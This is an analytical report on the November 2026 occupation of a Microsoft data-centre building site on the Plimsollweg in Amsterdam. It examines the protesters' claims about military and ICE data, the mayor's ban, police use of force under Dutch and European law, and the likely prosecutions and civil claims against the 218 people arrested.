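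Azure customers generally choose a region, meaning a group of data centres, rather than a particular address. The servers in the Al Munasseq logs belong to the region Microsoft calls West Europe. The company has not announced whether the Plimsollweg building will join that region, but Boekholt-O'Sullivan expects that the building may hold data from Microsoft's cloud services, as other Dutch data centres do. If it joins, it could store data from any customer in the region, including the Israeli defence ministry, without anyone at Microsoft having planned a military role for it.

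Outsiders would struggle to notice if the campus stored an army's internal archive. A large hard disk holds about 30 terabytes, so fewer than 400 disks could store one copy of all 11,500 terabytes, with no visible effect on the electricity use of a 78 MW campus. Pure DC, as the landlord, would not normally have access to its tenant's data. Researchers can sometimes trace which servers a public app contacts, but they can't do this for an internal archive. Regulators and prosecutors can demand records if they open a case. Otherwise the public depends on leaks, which is how it learned of both the phone recordings and the Dutch servers behind Al Munasseq.

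The protesters can therefore reasonably argue that the building might serve the Israeli military, because Microsoft's other Dutch data centres have done so and the ministry is still a customer. Timmer went further by predicting that it would serve warfare, but no public evidence links this building to any military customer, and the 2025 investigation gives Israel a reason to store sensitive data elsewhere.

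### The claim about ICE

Geef Tegengas's accusation that Microsoft hosts data for ICE is credible, because Microsoft publicly named ICE as a cloud customer in 2018, but the statement as quoted by Joop gives no evidence for it. The service Microsoft described in 2018 was Azure Government, a separate cloud for American public bodies that runs from data centres in the United States.

That makes ICE's link to Amsterdam much weaker than the Israeli military's. There is no Dutch precedent comparable to the Israeli military storage that Microsoft confirmed in 2025, and an American agency has little reason to keep its files in Europe. But outsiders could not easily check whether ICE did so, as with the Israeli military, and Microsoft's terms do not exclude ICE as a customer. The worry that American authorities could access other people's data under the CLOUD Act is better founded, and Boekholt-O'Sullivan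 acknowledged this risk. It would apply to servers on the Plimsollweg whether or not ICE rented space on them.

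## The mayor's ban and the police's use of force

Amsterdam's mayor, Femke Halsema, probably banned the occupation of the Plimsollweg site but left people free to demonstrate near it. Press reports do not include the text of her order, its legal basis or any letter about it to the city council, so the scope of the ban is inferred from what the police said and what reporters saw.

### What the ban covered

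The only direct report of a ban is half a sentence in a midday ANP article, carried by Dagblad010, about activists climbing the fence. ANP wrote that the mayor had banned "the action", which could mean the occupation, everything Geef Tegengas had planned or any protest on the street. But Hart van Nederland reported that police stopped demonstrators on their way to "the designated demonstration location", which suggests that the mayor had not banned all protest.

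The police's conduct also suggests that the ban was narrow. No report describes them breaking up Fossielvrij NL's demonstration outside the fence, and Gore-Langton reports that they let a demonstration continue after the morning's confrontation. They later arrested people on suspicion of trespass rather than of joining a banned protest. This is weak evidence, because trespass was the obvious offence on a closed site whatever the ban covered.

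No report gives the designated location. It may have been the Plimsollweg, where Fossielvrij had publicly announced its demonstration. If it was somewhere else, the supporters at the fence were also outside the designated location, and the police chose to tolerate them.

Amsterdam has designated protest locations before. The announcement *Amsterdam verplaatst demonstratie SVN naar Museumplein* records that in 2022 the mayor, the chief public prosecutor and the police chief moved a demonstration by the group Samen voor Nederland from the Dam, the city's central square, to Museumplein. The protest itself was legal, but anyone who went to the Dam anyway would have been defying the authorities. ANP's word "banned" and the police's word "designated" could both describe a single order of this kind.

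A Rotterdam order from June 2026 shows in more detail how a city can restrict Geef Tegengas while still letting it demonstrate. Climate groups had called for a mass action in the port on 26 and 27 June. According to Gemeente Rotterdam's *Wom besluit* (2026), Geef Tegengas gave notice of a stationary demonstration of up to 1,000 people on the first day, and the city agreed to accommodate it. Nobody gave notice for the second day, when the city expected 700 to 1,000 people at an unknown location. The deputy mayor therefore prohibited action that day at gas terminals, industrial companies and pipelines, on the railway and on several waterways. He also barred people from carrying objects clearly meant for a long stay or a blockade.

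Protest elsewhere in the port remained possible, and the city still offered to help find another location. If a news agency had reported only that Rotterdam had banned the action, readers would have got much the same impression as they did in the Amsterdam case.

Amsterdam also banned all demonstrations by emergency decree in November 2024, after attacks on Israeli football supporters. The activist Frank van der Linde challenged the decree in court, arguing that it contradicted Halsema's statements that the right to demonstrate was sacrosanct, according to NL Times' *Activist wants Amsterdam emergency decree removed through summary proceedings* (2024). Nothing in the coverage of the Plimsollweg suggests that she used such a decree there.

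### When a Dutch mayor may restrict a protest

The Dutch constitution protects the right to demonstrate, and the Public Assemblies Act (*Wet openbare manifestaties*, or Wom) sets out how a mayor may limit it. The act permits restrictions on only three grounds: to protect health, to serve the interests of traffic, and to prevent or combat disorder. Before a protest in a public place, the mayor can impose conditions or, if one of those grounds requires it, a ban. She can also ban a protest if the organisers fail to give the required notice. During the protest, she can give instructions and can order people to disperse if they break the rules or one of the three grounds requires it.

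A mayor may not restrict a protest because of its content, so it would have been unlawful for Halsema to restrict this one because the activists opposed Microsoft or chanted about Palestine.

The mayor's best argument would have been preventing disorder, given the two earlier actions at the site that summer. A lack of notice might have been another, since the October call that Krebbers published named no address. But Geef Tegengas could still have contacted the city privately, as it did in Rotterdam for one of the two days.

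The act treats streets and squares differently from places that are not open to the public, such as a fenced building site. In places closed to the public, the mayor can order an end to a demonstration to protect health or prevent disorder. But she did not need a ban to make the occupation unlawful, because the activists had no permission to be there.

The ban therefore changed little for the people inside. It probably mattered more outside, where it helped the police decide whom to hold back.

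### Does the right to assemble cover an occupation?

Article 11 of the European Convention on Human Rights protects "peaceful assembly". A government may restrict it only if the restriction is prescribed by law, serves a legitimate aim such as preventing disorder or protecting other people's rights, and is necessary in a democratic society.

This right does not normally include the use of someone else's land. In *Appleby v United Kingdom* (2003), the owner of a private shopping centre had refused to let campaigners collect signatures there. The European Court of Human Rights ruled against the campaigners because they could reach the public in other ways. It left open an exception for cases where a ban on entering private property would prevent any effective protest. That exception is unlikely to help the occupiers of the Plimsollweg, who could have protested at the fence with everyone else.

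Protesters who force their way in still keep some protection. In *Taranenko v Russia* (2014), about 40 activists had pushed past guards into a government building in Moscow, locked themselves in an office and damaged furniture. The court accepted that the police could arrest and remove them. It still found a violation, because a year in detention before trial and a suspended prison sentence were out of proportion to what Taranenko had done. By the same reasoning, the Amsterdam police could clear the building site but had to treat the people on it proportionately.

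The court also looks at what each person did. Someone who stays peaceful keeps the protection of Article 11 even if others nearby become violent. A person who fought an officer over an angle grinder is therefore in a different legal position from both a Fossielvrij supporter who shouted encouragement from the street and someone who climbed in and sat quietly on the concrete.

### The case for the police

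The police can argue that they tried to prevent the break-in before they used force. According to their account in Nieuws.nl, the confrontation over the tools began only after they had repeatedly asked for them to be handed in. Their suspicion of a break-in was reasonable, since activists did break into the site that day, using ladders they had brought and cutting through the fence.

The police did not say which law entitled them to demand the equipment. A clause like Rotterdam's, against objects meant for a blockade, would have given them that power. Many Dutch municipalities also ban carrying burglary tools in public, although an angle grinder has many innocent uses. If the officers had no legal basis for the demand, it would seem less likely that the resistance started the trouble.

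Safety was also a good reason to keep more people out of the site, although the police did not give this reason in their published statements. A fall from the crane or scaffolding could have killed someone, and the flares that Corder and Naishadham reported added to the danger. These risks were an equally good reason not to rush the people already on the crane and scaffolding.

The police seem to have been patient with the occupiers, waiting about three hours and then giving them a chance to leave before clearing the site. Hart van Nederland's account of the clearance mentions shields but no batons or pepper spray. The serious objections are about what happened in the morning.

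### Batons and pepper spray at the fence

The two reports of the clash at the fence probably describe the same few minutes, but they suggest different reasons for the use of batons and pepper spray. Joop's report suggests that the police were stopping people from getting in. ANP reported that the police were controlling the roughly 30 activists left outside, which could also mean that officers were subduing people who had already failed to get in.

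Under Dutch law, police may use force only if its purpose justifies it and milder means would not work, and they must give a warning first if possible. The rules allow pepper spray for bringing aggressive people under control, among other purposes. An officer could therefore easily justify spraying someone who was attacking a colleague, but it would be much harder to justify spraying someone who had given up and was standing by the fence.

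The numbers give some support to the critics. ANP wrote that police were present in large numbers, so they might have been able to surround 30 people instead of hitting them. NOS reported that they did surround activists at some point that morning. Using pepper spray on someone on a ladder is also risky, because they may fall when they can no longer see.

However, dozens of people were getting through or over the fence at the time, and the officers had to act quickly. If they failed to stop someone, they might later have to bring that person down from the scaffolding. The site covered more than two hectares, so even a large police presence did not guarantee enough officers where people broke through.

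The European court ruled on a similar use of pepper spray in *Oya Ataman v Turkey* (2006). Police had used it to disperse about 50 people demonstrating in an Istanbul square without having given notice. The court found a violation of the right to assemble because the group had posed no danger to public order beyond possibly disrupting traffic, and the authorities should have shown more tolerance. The Amsterdam police have a better case because they were facing a break-in, but anyone at the fence who was no longer trying to enter was in a position closer to that of the Istanbul demonstrators.

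The police were probably justified in using some force to stop the break-in. It is impossible to judge from the press reports whether they needed to use as much as they did, because the reports do not establish whether officers gave a warning at the fence, how many people they hit or sprayed, or what those people were doing at the time. Video of the fence and the reports that Dutch officers must make to a superior after using force would help answer these questions.

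### Political scrutiny

Anke Bakker, the Partij voor de Dieren councillor at the support demonstration, objected to the police violence on the day. Het Parool, quoted by Joop, wrote that she was shocked by the "stories" about what had happened when activists stormed the site, so she was apparently relying on other people's accounts. She planned to ask the Amnesty International observers for their assessment and then raise the matter with Halsema in the council.

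This was a sensible plan. Bakker's party has campaigned against the data centre in the Tweede Kamer, and Halsema could more easily dismiss a complaint from an opponent of the project than a complaint backed by independent observers. Halsema was also the right person to question, because a Dutch mayor has authority over the police when they maintain public order and answers to the council for how she uses it. The public prosecutor is responsible for criminal investigations, so the council cannot expect Halsema to decide what happens to the suspects.

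Amnesty does not appear to have published findings about the policing that day. Its observers' presence does not in itself suggest misconduct, since they would record good policing as well as bad. Press reports from 6 and 7 November mention no injuries among protesters or officers and no formal complaints against the police. This is only weak evidence that there were none, because bruises and sore eyes often go unreported and people can complain weeks later. The reports came too early to cover a council debate, and it is unclear whether one followed in November or December.

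The national government already wanted to give mayors more power over protests. In a June letter to parliament, *Evaluatie Wet openbare manifestaties* (Ministeries van BZK en JenV, 2026), the interior and justice ministers wrote that the number of demonstrations had more than tripled in ten years and that the great majority passed without incident. They proposed giving mayors a new power to move demonstrators elsewhere. Under such a power, the police could perhaps have driven the occupiers away from the Plimsollweg and released them, without treating them as criminal suspects. That would be milder for the individual, but it would also make it easier to remove people who had committed no offence.

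The coalition agreement between D66, CDA and VVD had justified tighter rules by arguing that protests sometimes turn into large-scale disruption. NJCM (2026), a Dutch association of human rights lawyers, replied in February that politicians were paying disproportionate attention to the few demonstrations where incidents occur. The occupation is one of those few, and supporters of the plans can cite it as a vivid example of disruption. But the police cleared the site the same day under existing law, so it is weak evidence that mayors need more power.

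## The arrests, the criminal complaint and possible prosecutions

Police arrested 218 people, but only the one held over theft spent the night in a cell. That person went home on Saturday, according to a police spokesperson cited by Hart van Nederland. No news report up to early December 2026 mentions charges, dismissals or an estimate of the damage.

Dutch law probably explains why the police kept one person, suspected of theft, overnight and quickly released the other 217. Police can hold any suspect for some hours of questioning, but can keep someone longer only if the offence is serious enough to allow pre-trial detention, which theft is and ordinary trespass is not. The night in a cell is therefore weak evidence that the case for theft was strong, and the quick releases do not mean that the police had lost interest in the others.

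Going home did not end anyone's case. In April 2026, police in Maastricht arrested 20 pro-Palestinian protesters who had occupied university premises, then released them all while prosecutors investigated (Observant, *Activists arrested after occupation; Public Prosecution Service to investigate*, 2026). Prosecutors have six years to charge someone with trespass, so a month without news from Amsterdam is normal.

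No report describes a prosecution over the June occupation of the Plimsollweg site or the acid attack there in July, so these earlier actions don't help predict what will happen.

### The complaint

ANP reported on the Saturday that "the data centre" was filing a complaint of trespass, criminal damage and burglary. The Dutch wording, *doet aangifte*, can mean that somebody had already gone to the police or was about to. ANP did not name the company, which was probably Pure DC or one of its subsidiaries. A contractor could also have reported the theft of its own tools. Microsoft is the least likely complainant, since it will not move in until the building is ready.

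An *aangifte* is a formal report of a crime to the police and does not itself start a prosecution. Prosecutors could have pursued the trespassers without one, and the company cannot end a case by withdrawing its report. After the University of Amsterdam reported trespass and vandalism during a protest, its *Update demonstration at Science Park* (2024) similarly explained that the mayor, the prosecution service and the police would decide whether and how to act.

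If prosecutors drop the case, the company can ask the court of appeal to order them to continue.

### What prosecutors would have to prove

The complaint covers three of the offences in this table. The other two are plain theft, which is the basis of any burglary charge, and public violence, which prosecutors sometimes charge when a crowd causes damage.

| Offence in the Criminal Code | What the prosecutor must prove | Maximum prison sentence |
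|---|---|---|
| Trespass (article 138) | The suspect unlawfully entered enclosed land that someone else was using, or stayed there unlawfully after an order to leave | 1 year, or a third more if people acted together |
| Criminal damage (article 350) | The suspect deliberately and unlawfully damaged or destroyed someone else's property | 2 years |
| Theft (article 310) | The suspect took someone else's property, intending to treat it as their own | 4 years |
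| Burglary (article 311) | The suspect committed theft after breaking or climbing in | 6 years |
| Public violence (article 141) | The suspect made a significant contribution to open violence by a group against people or property | 4 years and 6 months |

Trespass is by far the easiest offence to prove. Parliament raised the maximum sentence from six months to a year in the law that made squatting a crime (Staatsblad, 2010). The offence applies only to land that is closed to the public. Police arrested 169 people for trespass during an occupation of the University of Amsterdam's Roeterseiland campus, the largest comparable set of arrests in the city. Prosecutors later concluded that those arrests were unjustified because anyone may enter the campus, according to Erasmus Magazine's *169 demonstrators at UvA wrongfully arrested*. The Plimsollweg protesters can hardly use that argument, since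 they had to climb over a fence or go through a hole in it.

Those arrested could still dispute that they were inside. Some of the 218 may have been arrested on the street, so the police need a record of where officers found each person. The defence raised this problem in Rechtbank Rotterdam's *ECLI:NL:RBROT:2023:7535* (2023), a case about a protest at a milk factory where officers had counted 14 people on the premises but arrested 15. The judge decided that those officers had miscounted and convicted the defendant, because another officer had watched the protesters on the ground all the way from the railing to the police bus. That is much harder to do with some 200 people and three city buses than with ten people, although photographs and video may provide the missing evidence.

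Criminal damage is harder to prove. The hole in the fence and the graffiti show that somebody committed the offence, but being present is not a crime in itself. Prosecutors would need to identify who caused the damage or show that others cooperated closely and deliberately. They would have a better chance with the fence than with the graffiti, because getting through the fence was part of a joint plan. According to the dpa report in InternetUA, the police meant to question everyone but suspected only several people of damaging property, which suggests that they recognised the difficulty.

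The word "burglary" in the complaint makes the protest sound worse than the evidence so far supports. In Dutch law, breaking into a site without stealing or trying to steal is trespass, with criminal damage if someone cuts the fence. A burglary charge therefore depends on the items the police said were "presumably" stolen, which are good evidence only against whoever was carrying them and almost none against anyone else. A suspect could also deny having meant to keep them, for example by saying they had borrowed a helmet before climbing the scaffolding.

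Other charges are possible. Taking part in a demonstration that the mayor has banned is itself a minor offence. Anyone who fought the officers over the tools could also be charged with resisting the police. Under the College van procureurs-generaal's *Richtlijn voor strafvordering wederspannigheid* (2023), prosecutors normally seek a €500 fine for a first offender who only pulled and tugged. But the police said they made the arrests for trespass, and no report mentions a suspect held for resistance.

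### What prosecutors can do

A Dutch prosecutor can drop a case because the evidence is too thin or because prosecution would not serve the public interest. For a minor offence, the prosecutor can also send a penalty order (*strafbeschikking*), which imposes a fine or community service without a judge. The suspect then has two weeks to object, and an objection leads to a trial. The most serious option is to summon the suspect to court, and only a court can impose a prison sentence.

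The maximum penalties are a poor guide to what protesters would get. The *Richtlijn voor strafvordering huis- en lokaalvredebreuk* (2015), a guideline from the College van procureurs-generaal, the board that heads the prosecution service, covers trespass on enclosed premises or land. It sets a fine of €225 for a first offender acting alone, and acting with others counts against the suspect. For a second offence, it sets a fine of €325 or 24 hours of community service. For repeat offenders, prosecutors ask for 36 hours of community service or 18 days in prison.

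If all 218 people paid €225, the state would receive €49,050. That would hardly deter a well-organised group from returning. The steps for repeat offenders matter more, because Timmer has promised further protests until construction stops. A penalty order also leaves a criminal record, even if the amount is small, which gives suspects a reason to object and argue their case before a judge.

Objections from 200 people would be a lot of work for the courts. According to the defence lawyer Willem Jebbink in Boeddhistisch Dagblad, prosecutors faced a similar problem after Extinction Rebellion's actions in Amsterdam in October 2019, and chose seven people to test whether a judge would impose fines before deciding what to do with the rest. Test cases would also suit the Plimsollweg suspects, since most of them probably did much the same thing.

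Official policy offers some support both for prosecuting protesters and for leaving peaceful ones alone. Two months before the occupation, the Dutch cabinet (Kabinet, 2026) told parliament that the right to demonstrate did not entitle people to break rules deliberately and systematically, and in principle did not prevent prosecution for violence or for dangerous actions such as those on motorways and railways. In future, it wanted the authorities to use a planned power to move peaceful groups of demonstrators, and to reserve targeted arrests for individuals suspected of several offences or more serious ones. Applied to the Plimsollweg, that approach would single out the people suspected of theft or damage. The proposal is not yet law, and the cabinet hopes to start a consultation on it in early 2027.

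In its January memo, *A4 Demonstraties* (2026), the prosecution service called for a change to the Public Assemblies Act so that the authorities could make full use of criminal law, and for simpler rules for moving demonstrators. Amsterdam's prosecutors can charge people with trespass without that change, but the memo makes them less likely to drop all 218 cases as a matter of policy.

### How courts have treated similar protests

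The closest precedent is the case against activists at a Rotterdam milk factory. On 16 April 2021, about 30 activists from Extinction Rebellion and Animal Rebellion went to the factory to demand that it switch to plant-based milk. Five climbed the milk towers and others locked themselves together on the ground. Executives came to negotiate but made no promises, and the activists refused to leave. At 13:23 police gave them a final order to leave, and 15 people were arrested. The prosecutor later asked for a fine of €100 each, less than half the guideline amount.

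The defence argued that a conviction would violate the protesters' rights to free expression and assembly, because the protest had been peaceful and had caused no damage. The judge disagreed, reasoning that the law on trespass protects other people's right to use their property undisturbed, and that the activists had stayed all morning when they could have joined the demonstrators on the public road outside.

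Rechtbank Rotterdam found all 15 guilty but imposed no punishment. The offence was minor and the protest had been peaceful. The judge thought it would have been enough to remove the activists and ban them from the premises, and did not want to discourage other people from demonstrating.

A March 2016 protest at a trade fair in the Amsterdam RAI convention centre ended in much the same way. Demonstrators handed out leaflets and wore placards at the stand of a construction company that built facilities for rejected asylum seekers, and the exhibitor wanted them to leave. Hoge Raad's *ECLI:NL:HR:2019:1633* (2019), a Dutch supreme court case, describes proceedings in which the offence was found proven but undeserving of punishment. The police had also been wrong to keep holding a suspect after questioning ended, but this did not bar the prosecution.

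The Roeterseiland arrests show that people at the same protest can face different legal outcomes. Police cleared the campus with a bulldozer and batons while some people threw stones and fireworks. Prosecutors dropped 169 cases and said they would have done so even if the arrests had been for violence, because they had too little evidence against those individuals. One other protester was convicted of public violence, Erasmus Magazine reported.

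Much of the Rotterdam reasoning also applies to the Plimsollweg occupation. Fossielvrij NL was demonstrating just outside the fence, so the occupiers had an obvious lawful alternative, and the police gave them a chance to take it. The occupiers had also been inside for about three hours. A trespass conviction therefore seems likely for anyone the police can place on the site.

The sentence is harder to predict. The Rotterdam judge relied on the absence of disorder at the milk factory, where nobody cut a hole in the fence. In Amsterdam someone did, and the police describe a violent entry. But the Amsterdam building site was idle that Friday, whereas the factory's executives had to interrupt their work. European human rights law requires judges to look at each defendant separately, so a judge could well fine the person who cut the fence and let someone who sat quietly on the concrete go unpunished.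 The Rotterdam judgment came 28 months after the protest, so the Amsterdam suspects may have a long wait.

### Damages and a ban from the site

Pure DC can seek compensation itself, either as a victim within a criminal trial or by suing the protesters in a civil court. The railway operator NS filed a damage claim in May 2026 after activists blocked the tracks at Utrecht Centraal for about two hours, according to NL Times' *Extinction Rebellion* page.

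The crowd would be less of an obstacle in a civil claim, because Pure DC would not have to prove who held the cutters. Under Dutch civil law, members of a group can each be liable for all the damage if the risk of it should have kept them from taking part. Pure DC would still need the names of the people it wanted to sue, and people who only shouted support from the street would have a good defence.

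The small size of the claim is a bigger difficulty. A section of fence and some cleaning would cost little compared with an investment of more than €1 billion, and the legal fees could easily exceed the compensation. Lost working time would be worth more, but Pure DC could claim for it only by showing that the site was idle because of the protest.

If the company mainly wants to prevent another occupation, asking a civil judge to bar named activists from the site, with a penalty payment for each breach, would be more useful than seeking compensation. The judge would have to weigh the company's property rights against the right to protest, and a ban limited to the fenced site would be easier to justify than one covering the street outside. The order would bind only the people or organisations it named, so Geef Tegengas could still recruit others.
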